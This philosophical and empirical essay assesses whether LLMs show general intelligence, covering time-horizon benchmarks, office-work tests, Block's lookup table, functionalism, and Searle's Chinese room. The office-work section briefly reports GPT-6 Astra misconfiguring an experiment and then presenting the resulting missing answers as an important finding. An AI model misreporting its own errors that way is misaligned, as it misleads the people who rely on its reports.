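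These estimates are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of growth barely changed under different assumptions, but plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people could more than double or halve the horizons.

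People fail at long tasks too. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A model that succeeds half the time is therefore closer to a skilled person than that rate suggests. METR also cannot determine the task length at which a model would succeed 99 times out of 100, a reasonable standard for many jobs. METR (2026) estimates that measuring this would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

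METR's results also show that GPT-5's ability was uneven. Its 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures were fairly consistent across attempts at the same task, but the time a task takes a person was not enough on its own to predict them.

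The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Naam finds that the September estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own 80 percent horizon for real work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matches the estimates to the models that the companies used, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

The human baseline may explain part of the gap. METR compares its tasks to work for a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and experienced staff can do the same work much faster. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. But METR's tasks are self-contained, precisely specified and automatically marked, and METR has found that models do worse on messier ones. With later models, the complaint about long tasks no longer applies to well-specified software work, but it still has considerable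 force for everyday work.

### Office work and judgement

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, but every piece of work had faults that would have led an editor or manager to reject it or send it back.

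The models were better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a designer given the same task drew a simple one.

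The average score slightly understates the models' performance because Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models still did not meet the employee standard, and neither did four others.

Other tests support the same conclusion. By OpenAI's own figures, collected in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which covers office work. ORGWorld simulates nine-hour workdays in which models' responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable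 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

METR found a similar split between models' performance on well-specified tasks and on tasks that need judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) judged the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did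 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Some of these results are more relevant to the commentary's claim than others. Most people couldn't design a useful test of AI or do the work of Epoch's researchers, so a model that fails at either may still match an ordinary individual. The philosophical task is stronger evidence because it compares models directly with people. The misread instructions also matter more, since we expect almost everyone to follow instructions. Of the weaknesses that Quattrociocchi and colleagues listed in February, the need for people to frame the task and check the result has held up best. Proofs of famous conjectures later in the year made their description of the mathematical results as isolated successes the least convincing of their points.

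### The economic objection

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also find the economic evidence hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite analyses from 2023 suggesting that AI could reliably do only a small part of the work in a typical occupation. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. In a 2025 report they mention, only a minority of companies saw meaningful returns from AI.

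The commentary's reply is that profit is not part of intelligence. This is right about the concept, since a teacher doesn't become less intelligent by retiring. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the economic figures as evidence, not as a definition. If a cheap system could do almost every cognitive task a person can, we would expect employers to gain a lot from it.

Their evidence is weak, however. The studies from 2023 don't show what models could do in 2026, and Acemoglu's figure is a forecast. Returns also depend on prices, laws, old habits and whether a company gives the system access to its files. Mitchell's example of radiology shows that employment can differ greatly from what a model's abilities would suggest. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but there is now a shortage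 of radiologists. Mitchell explains that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, because the person doing it has to see how they fit together and adapt when something changes. A model could therefore read scans very well and still be unable to do a radiologist's job.

Paid projects are a more direct test than national statistics. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of them to the required standard, and the best system at the time completed 2.5 percent. Almost half of the failed projects were finished but fell below a professional standard. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics, reading and writing in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore a poor guide to whether a client would accept its work.

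A defender of the commentary could fairly object that hardly any individual could complete projects in 23 professions either. But most adults can learn at least one job well enough to keep it with only occasional help. Models have taken over parts of jobs, such as making Epoch's basic charts, but none of the office tests from late 2026 shows a model doing a whole job at that level.

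## Can intelligence be inferred from behaviour alone?

Olympiad proofs and failed office tasks show what models do, and the commentary uses inference to the best explanation to get from such behaviour to intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates this with two friends who have fallen out badly. You hear that they were later seen jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up, because that is the best explanation you can think of. But if you then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, the jog is no longer a good reason to think they are friends again.

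Scientists reason in the same way. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and observers later found Neptune. But the philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that this method may only give us "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

Many philosophers think we know about other people's minds by inference from their behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Robert Pargetter argued that thoughts and feelings explain what people do better than alternatives such as God controlling everyone else like puppets. The same reasoning can extend to animals that behave quite differently from us. The Nature commentary extends it to machines, stating in a passage quoted at Daily Nous that "the same applies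 to artificial systems."

The philosopher Andrew Melnyk thinks that behaviour alone isn't enough to show that even another person is thinking. You also rely on knowing that thinking lies behind your own conversation, which gives you a reason to expect the same of a similar creature who talks as you do. If Melnyk is right, inferring thought from conversation already depends on background knowledge about the speaker, and much of that knowledge doesn't apply to an LLM.

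### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that behaves intelligently but has no intelligence. He used it to argue against behaviourism, the view that to have a mental capacity is just to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. On the version Block attacks, any system that can reply sensibly to whatever we say to it is intelligent.

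1. The programmers set a time limit, such as an hour. A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time.
2. They go through all these strings and keep every one that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
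4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

Ned Block imagined a machine that can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but only by matching text. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that sensible replies don't guarantee intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces them.

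Block also describes someone who plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The play looks brilliant until we learn the method, so we already accept that a performance can be a misleading sign of intelligence.

Block accepts that a machine could have intelligence of its own, rather than only its programmers'. If engineers built in general ways of learning and solving problems, he would credit the results to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents who fostered it. An LLM is closer to this kind of machine than to Block's lookup table, since nobody wrote its replies in advance.

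A few philosophers doubt that the table is as stupid as it seems. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines an intelligent program that someone converts automatically into an enormous table, as programmers sometimes do with small calculations to save time. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott argues, we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table has them too. This weakens the intuition that the table lacks intelligence, but the table still looks more like a pupil reading from an answer sheet, because somebody or something worked out the answers earlier. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its use of language, rather than its inner processes, reveals this. One possible sign is that a table written last year can't discuss this morning's news, though Block replies that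 an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

### Could anyone build the table?

Block knew the table would be absurdly large. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) identifies the underlying problem as exponential growth. On Block's figures, each extra sentence makes the table 10<sup>15</sup> times larger.

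Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how long a machine of this kind could last. Covering every possible conversation that contains *n* bits of information takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> entries. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10<sup>200</sup>. A table that filled this space could cover conversations of

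$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 664 \text{ bits.}$$

English carries about one bit per letter, so this is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014) explains in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that the limit is tighter because moving information takes time. Shieber's later blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), reduces the limit to a few seconds.

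The same calculation can be applied to LLMs. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a model with 175 billion parameters holds 2.8 trillion bits. Even if each reply took only one bit, the model could not memorise replies to every possible message longer than about 41 letters, or eight words. So an LLM that handles long and varied conversations must be doing something other than looking up complete replies, though it may still have memorised particular passages.

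A judge can try only a few conversations, so Shieber also works out what a sample can show. If a machine would reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picked 1,000 conversations at random, the chance that it would reply sensibly in more than three quarters of them is less than about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. Real judges don't choose at random. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment made small talk, so their games show much less about how GPT-4.5 would handle other subjects.

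Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argued in comments at Daily Nous and Leiter Reports that the commentary's informal definition of general intelligence fails because the look-up table would satisfy it. In principle, a large enough table could handle any task that involves typing, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table couldn't exist but calls this "beside the point". Once we know that a system without intelligence can produce the right behaviour, he says, its size is a separate question.

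That is a good answer if the commentary is defining what intelligence is. Shieber also grants that Block is right in principle. Some writers try to rescue the definition by limiting how much a system may store. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), for example, proposes a score that falls towards zero as a table grows. A table of 1,000 entries of 100 bits each scores about 0.0001. But a storage limit is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adds one concedes Block's main point, as Block noticed when considering a similar proposal.

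The impossibility of the table matters much more to an inference to the best explanation, which compares explanations that could be true of the machine in front of us. A table larger than the universe isn't one of them. Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

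### Is it bias to treat a machine differently?

Maudlin's main objection, which doesn't depend on the table, is that we judge a person's intelligence on more evidence than their conversation. We also know that they are a person using an ordinary brain and not reading answers from a phone. We first understand intelligence through what we do ourselves, and we credit others with it when we think they are doing something like it in an "appropriately similar" way.

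Maudlin compares judging intelligence by behaviour to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if you knew that many people were making convincing imitations and some might be on the shelf, you would look more closely, without being biased against any particular apple. Maudlin thinks we may likewise ask more of LLMs, because engineers deliberately built them and they never grew up or went to school. Living aliens made of silicon would have a better claim to be judged by their conversation, because they would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

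This is a strong reply to the commentary's charge of bias, because one extra fact can change which explanation is best, as it did with the joggers. But Maudlin also goes further. A reader at Daily Nous asked whether a machine that worked very differently from us could ever perform well enough for its performance alone to show intelligence, and Maudlin answered, "No, of course not." The fruit example doesn't support this, because it only gives us a reason to inspect the apple more carefully, and the apple might pass the inspection.

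### A worked example

A little probability theory makes the disagreement clearer. Let $I$ be the hypothesis that a speaker is intelligent, $R$ the rival hypothesis that it isn't, and $C$ the fact that it has just held a good hour-long conversation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of intelligence after the conversation:

$$P(I \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid I)\,P(I)}{P(C \mid I)\,P(I) + P(C \mid R)\,P(R)}$$

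- $P(I)$ is the probability of intelligence before the conversation, given what we already know about the speaker. $P(R)$ is $1 - P(I)$.
- $P(C \mid I)$ is the chance of a conversation this good if the speaker is intelligent.
- $P(C \mid R)$ is the chance of a conversation this good if it isn't.

All the numbers in the table are invented. In every row, an intelligent speaker has an 80 percent chance of producing the conversation.

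| What we know about the speaker | Intelligent, before | Chance of the conversation without intelligence | Intelligent, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unaided adult | 99% | 1% | 99.99% |
| A machine of unknown design | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| A machine trained on human conversation | 10% | 40% | 18% |
| The same trained machine, with a more open-minded judge | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| A machine that is either intelligent or Block's table | 10% | 80% | 10% |

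The judge starts with a 10 percent probability that each machine is intelligent. After the same conversation, the probability rises to 90 percent for the machine of unknown design but only to 18 percent for the one trained on human conversation, because that training offers another explanation of why a machine might sound human. If the rival explanation is Block's table, the conversation does not change the probability, because the table would converse just as well.

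The open-minded judge reaches 67 percent from the same information about training, so the starting probability matters too. A defender of the commentary could fairly ask why anyone should start at 10 percent. Starting low because of how engineers built the machine is reasonable, but starting low only because of a feeling that machines can't think is the bias the commentary criticises.

Other behaviour can also be much stronger evidence than conversation. Suppose the trained machine then solves a set of unfamiliar puzzles, which an intelligent system would have a 30 percent chance of solving and an unintelligent one a 1 percent chance. The probability that the machine is intelligent rises from 18 to 87 percent, provided that success at the puzzles is independent of success in conversation under each hypothesis. Knowing how a machine learned to talk therefore weakens only some of the evidence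 from its behaviour.

Nobody knows the actual probabilities, and for LLMs the chance of success without intelligence is the hardest to estimate. "It's just statistics" is too vague to predict whether a model will prove a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with adding "none of the above" to a list of scientific explanations. It could well be true, but it makes no definite predictions, so it is hardly an explanation. The stochastic-parrot objection was stronger when critics took it to imply that LLMs would fail on truly new problems, because results could then count against it.

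Failures are also relevant to judging intelligence from behaviour. A contributor to Leiter Reports describes a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum with several body parts labelled. The possums were fairly good, but a label such as "ear" might point to a foot. This is easier to explain if the model has learned what labelled drawings look like without connecting the words to the parts of an animal. Another contributor attributes the errors to developers having trained the image and language components separately and joined them imperfectly. The two explanations imply different results when developers train the components together, so further tests could help decide between them.

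### Does the mechanism already explain everything?

In a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci argues that statistically optimised token prediction is enough to explain LLMs' behaviour, without appealing to intelligence. We have no such alternative explanation when people behave intelligently, and in Vannacci's view we don't need one, because our concept of intelligence comes from humans. On this view, establishing AGI would take evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

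No physical system seems able to meet that standard. Brains have a mechanism too, made of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. If neuroscientists one day explained every word a person says in terms of those cells, we would conclude that they had found out how human intelligence works, not that the person had never been intelligent. Block reports a related thought experiment by the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only other molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience.

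Two explanations of the same event can both be true. A chess computer's circuits fully explain each of its moves, but it is also correct, and usually more helpful, to say that it moved a rook to protect its king. An explanation based on mechanism conflicts with one based on intelligence only if the mechanism rules out intelligence. Block argues that a lookup table's mechanism does rule it out, by showing how little the table does. Vannacci would need a similar argument about LLMs.

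Vannacci can reply that humans are a special case because our concept of intelligence comes from them. Block considers a similar idea when he asks what we should say if people turned out to work like the look-up table. If "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human beings, then humans are intelligent however their brains work. But this reply applies only to humans, and doesn't show that a machine with a known mechanism lacks intelligence.

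Token prediction is also a much less complete explanation than the letter suggests. It describes what the first stage of training rewards and how a model produces text, but not what the network has learned to do in order to predict well. Weak models that wrote nonsense also predicted tokens, so token prediction alone can't explain why later models can write proofs. Vannacci acknowledges that the complexity of LLMs makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, goes further. He told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems, and says that nobody has a detailed account of how their abilities emerged.

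If Bergen is right, we don't yet have the sufficient explanation that Vannacci relies on. But our ignorance isn't evidence that LLMs are intelligent. The missing explanation could describe something like reasoning or a very large collection of shortcuts, and the authors can't rule out the shortcuts just because nobody has found them all.

### Evidence from inside the models

Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal activity produces its outputs, sometimes by changing part of that activity and seeing what happens to the answer. Suppose they suspect that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third to the subtotal. They look for activity that seems to represent the subtotal, replace it with the activity for a different subtotal, and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. If it reliably does, they have good evidence that the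 network calculates the sum rather than just recalling it.

The induction heads that Anthropic found in LLMs are one example of a learned procedure. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites later research by the company suggesting that LLMs can represent their own and other people's goals and plan before they write. For instance, a model might choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. Block's table doesn't plan, because the whole line is already stored.

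The evidence on whether LLMs have systematic models of the world is mixed, which is less favourable to the commentary's argument, but the commentary sidesteps the problem by defining a world model loosely. In a passage that Ali Hasan quotes at Daily Nous, it says that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A look-up table with answers to enough "what if" questions would meet this definition, so the argument needs evidence of how a model reaches its predictions as well as evidence that they are right.

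Many current models write out their reasoning before answering. In this text, a model sets subgoals, tracks which ones it has completed, and returns to an earlier step after a dead end. But the contributor who describes this warns that the text may not faithfully reflect the computation that produces the answer. Written reasoning is therefore more behaviour to explain, and researchers have to check it against what happens in the network before treating it as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

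Interpretability research so far supports the commentary's case against anyone who thinks that LLMs only retrieve text. However, this research is relevant only if it matters how a system produces its behaviour, which supports Maudlin on method. The commentary's argument is consistent with this point. We usually judge people without looking inside their heads because we have no practical way to do so, but such evidence is still relevant when we can get it.

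This research is less helpful for deciding whether LLMs work in a way that is "appropriately similar" to ours. Maudlin admits that we don't understand how our own intelligence works either, so researchers would be comparing one partly understood process with another. Block's standard doesn't require that comparison. In Block's other thought experiment, we trade with Martians, read their contributions to our journals and enjoy their films, then discover that their minds process information very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent. Block's objection to the look-up table is that its processing lacks the necessary "richness", perhaps because it never applies general principles of learning or problem solving. An LLM that calculates subtotals and plans its sentences has more of this richness than the table, but Block admits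 to not knowing exactly what richness is or how much of it intelligence requires.

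## Does the claim depend on functionalism, and is it circular?

Block objected only to how the look-up table produced its replies. Whether that should matter depends on what a mental state is. Eryk Salvaggio and Edward Feser, two critics of the *Nature* commentary, think its four authors assumed the wrong answer to this question. Salvaggio calls the assumption functionalism.

### Functionalism and behaviourism

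The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. The role includes the state's causes and its effects on other mental states and behaviour. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing and a wish for it to stop. In humans, certain nerve fibres may play this role. If something made of silicon played the same role in a Martian, the Martian would be in pain too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states with mousetraps and keys, which we also identify by what they do.

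Behaviourism, an older view, leaves out the inner states. In its philosophical version, to say that Henry has a toothache is only to say that he is disposed to moan and rub his jaw.

Suppose two programs can give the day of the week for any date from 2000 to 2099. One counts the days since a fixed date, allows for leap years and divides by seven. The other finds the date in a stored list of 36,525 entries. They give the same answers, so a behaviourist has to say that both know the calendar or that neither does. A functionalist can treat them differently, because the first program goes through inner states that the second lacks, such as a running total of days, and each state helps to cause the next. Now suppose a clerk works through the first program's steps with pencil and paper. The clerk and the computer are made of different materials, but for this task they share the organisation that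 matters to a functionalist.

Philosophers largely gave up behaviourism because what people do depends on several mental states at once. Someone may believe that it will rain and still leave their umbrella at home because they like getting wet. Hilary Putnam's early version of functionalism deals with this by describing a mind as a set of rules of the form "in state S, given input I, go to state T and produce output O." These rules include internal states, while a behaviourist uses only the inputs and outputs.

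### Which view does the commentary need?

The commentary states, in a sentence Feser quotes, that "intelligence is a functional property that can be realized in different substrates." The part about substrates, or materials, is weaker than functionalism. Even Searle, one of functionalism's best-known opponents, accepted it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he allowed that Martians might understand things with brains made of different materials.

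"Functional property" can refer to a system's inner organisation or just to what the system does. The second sense is common in AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls most current systems "functionalists" because their outputs resemble those of natural minds while their mechanisms differ. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish five levels of functional description. The first is behaviour, the second is computation, and the deepest includes the organism's relation to its environment.

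The commentary's starting definition, the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, fits the looser sense, but its inference to the best explanation doesn't. As Block explains, the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle held that a glass's brittleness is merely the fact that it breaks easily, not the cause of its breaking. If intelligence were likewise merely the fact that a system behaves intelligently, it couldn't explain that behaviour. The commentary's argument therefore requires intelligence to be something in the system that produces the behaviour and could exist in more than one material, which is much closer to functionalism. Block describes a plausible view of this kind, on which being intelligent is a matter of having beliefs, desires and other states that change one another and respond to the senses in certain ways.

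### Salvaggio's charge of circularity

Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, replied to the commentary in an essay that Tech Policy Press published on 9 February 2026.

1. The commentary relies on functionalism, which assumes that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.
2. Engineers designed LLMs to produce the signs by which functionalists judge.
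3. It is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it.
4. So good results show only that an LLM behaves as if it were intelligent.

For instance, a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law. Salvaggio thinks that saying it actually knows the law is a further inference.

The view in the first step is behaviourism, not functionalism. In *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, a short summary of the essay, Salvaggio calls behaviour a "useless framework" for judging models that engineers designed to pass "behavioral tests". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Georges Rey similarly objected that Searle treated functionalism as if it ignored what happens inside a system, when it "cares how things are done."

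Salvaggio describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, through an impulse to produce and resolve doubt, so that one can weigh evidence in a changing world. This would suit a functionalist quite well, because it describes the state by its role, and researchers could look for something that plays the same role inside an LLM. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues similarly that if the most efficient way to predict text is to build an internal model of how the world works, with parts that correspond to concepts such as honesty and risk, then on a functionalist view the system understands those concepts. Salvaggio's use of the wrong label doesn't defeat the objection, though, because nearly all of the commentary's evidence is behaviour.

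Salvaggio also writes that engineers built LLMs "for the explicit task of deceiving functionalists", which is only partly true. It fits the Turing test, in which GPT-4.5 had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. It also partly fits training on human ratings, because a rater may prefer a plausible answer to a correct one. But the first stage of training rewards accurate prediction of text, and the practice stage rewards correct answers to problems, whether or not anyone finds the model intelligent.

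An argument is circular only if it assumes its own conclusion, and a developer who trains a model for a test doesn't have to assume anything about the model's intelligence. But the training can make the test worthless as evidence if the model can easily pass without the ability in question. Suppose a teacher tests students on 100 French words from a list of 5,000. A student who steals the test beforehand can get full marks by learning those 100 words, which are only 2 percent of the list. If the teacher instead picks 100 new words at random for every test, a student who expects to score 90 percent has to learn about 4,500 words. A high score is then good evidence that the student knows most of the list, even if the student learned it for the test.

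The bar exam lies between these two cases. The questions on a new exam may be unfamiliar, but a model has read far more law, and probably far more past exams, than the examiners expected of any candidate. Salvaggio adds that current systems don't even behave as if they know the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. That may be a good criticism, but it is about their behaviour. It suggests that we need harder tests of legal work, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that behaviour is a useless guide.

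Unsolved problems provide a way out of the circularity. When Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, they had no existing proof to imitate, and the proof checker Lean confirmed every step regardless of how fluent the writing was. Salvaggio thinks that an LLM rearranges the user's own words and that the reader supplies the understanding. That describes a flattering chat much better than it describes a proof that a computer could check before anyone had time to read its 250,000 pages. Like the Olympiad medals, though, the proof is weaker evidence about tasks that no program can mark.

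Salvaggio does make an exception for programming, because code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. Code can run and still do the wrong thing, but the underlying idea is sound, since something other than the reader's impression determines whether the code is good. The same is true of a proof, a chess move, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, or a translated repair manual that a mechanic uses to fix an engine. The exception therefore covers a large part of what the commentary counts as cognitive work.

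On the other side, Salvaggio gives the examples of a study of police brutality and comfort for a lonely person. An LLM has never been beaten by police and can't keep anyone company. But a historian who has never been beaten can't describe the experience at first hand either, and we don't doubt the historian's intelligence. The examples show that some writing gets its value from who wrote it, but not whether the writer can think.

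### Feser and the stage magicians

Salvaggio thinks the usual tests can't show that LLMs are intelligent, while Feser claims that we already know they aren't. In his reply of 7 February, Feser compares AI to stage magic. However astonishing Penn and Teller's show is, we know that they are only simulating magic, because sleight of hand could never produce the real thing, even if real magic existed. Feser thinks engineers likewise design computers to produce the effects of intelligence by means that don't require any. He therefore rejects inference to the best explanation here, since nobody treats "Penn and Teller are using tricks" as a hypothesis that competes with sorcery to explain the evidence.

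The means Feser has in mind are operations on symbols. He argues that a program responds to a symbol's physical form (its syntax) and not to its meaning (its semantics). The letters "love" usually express the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters will usually produce suitable sentences, but it makes mistakes when the letters don't express that concept. In his view, more data or a better algorithm only makes the imitation more convincing.

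On Feser's account, intelligence is the capacity to form concepts and reason with them, and ability in mathematics, language and science is only a consequence of it. In the same way, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water shares these features despite its different composition. An LLM could therefore share our outward abilities without having the nature that produces them in us. The example can also support the opposite conclusion, since heavy water resembles ordinary water because its molecules have the same structure, with a heavier form of hydrogen.

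The comparison with magic works because real magic, by definition, would require more than sleight of hand. Feser's definition of intelligence doesn't mention computing, so he needs a separate reason to think that operations on symbols could never amount to forming concepts. His reason is that these operations respond only to physical properties, but that seems to be true of brains as well. A nerve cell responds to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. IntentionalityAnon, a commenter on Feser's post, asks how people learn what words mean when all their evidence is physical, including other people's behaviour. Someone who thinks the intellect isn't physical has an answer to this, and Feser refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for the full argument. But then the case against AI depends on the intellect not being physical, which is a much more controversial claim than the comparison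 with Penn and Teller suggests.

Imitating intelligence also differs from imitating pain. An actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any. Block asks how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. His eventual answer is the look-up table, which nobody could build.

Another reader asks Feser to name a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never produce. A defender replies that Feser's point doesn't depend on how good the simulation becomes, because a machine still wouldn't understand what it was doing. If that is right, a machine's successes can't count against Feser's view, but an LLM's mistakes, including the ones he mentions, can't support it either.

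### Searle's Chinese room

Feser takes the distinction between syntax and semantics from Searle, who defended it with a widely discussed thought experiment. Searle was arguing against the claim that programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. A reader can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so, and Schank's programs could draw conclusions of this kind.

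1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he identifies every symbol purely by its shape.
3. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in include stories and questions, and the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's.
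4. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. So running the program can't be what gives a computer understanding.

This argument challenges more than behaviourism. Searle in the room follows the right program and produces the right outputs, so if he is correct, the right computational organisation isn't enough for understanding.

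The most common response, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several philosophers reply that the result would be two minds in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking the room in Chinese where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not come from Searle's own beliefs or memories, so his failure to understand doesn't show that nothing in the system understands Chinese. Tim Maudlin, who rejected the commentary's argument from behaviour in 2026, made the same point against Searle in 1989.

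Another response is that the thought experiment relies on an unreliable intuition. Suppose Searle had to run a language model with 175 billion parameters by hand. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so at one operation per second he would need about 11,000 years to produce a single token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too slow to see. Our sense that a man with a rule book couldn't give rise to understanding may be equally misleading. Maudlin disagrees with those who think speed itself is essential to thought, and holds roughly that a slow system could still understand.

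Searle also considers a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But suppose surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips that responded to every signal just as the cells had. You would go on talking as before, and a follower of Searle would have to say that at some point you stopped meaning anything by your words. It's hard to see when that would happen, or how you or anyone else could tell.

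The reply most relevant to the commentary is the one about other minds, which is an early form of the commentary's argument. It says that if we know only from behaviour that other people understand Chinese, we should also credit a computer that behaves as well as they do. Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He agrees that we would reasonably credit a robot with a mind if its behaviour were indistinguishable from ours, but only until we learned that it was following a formal program. So the dispute still depends on whether a program can be enough for understanding, and judging people and machines by the same behavioural standard can't settle that.

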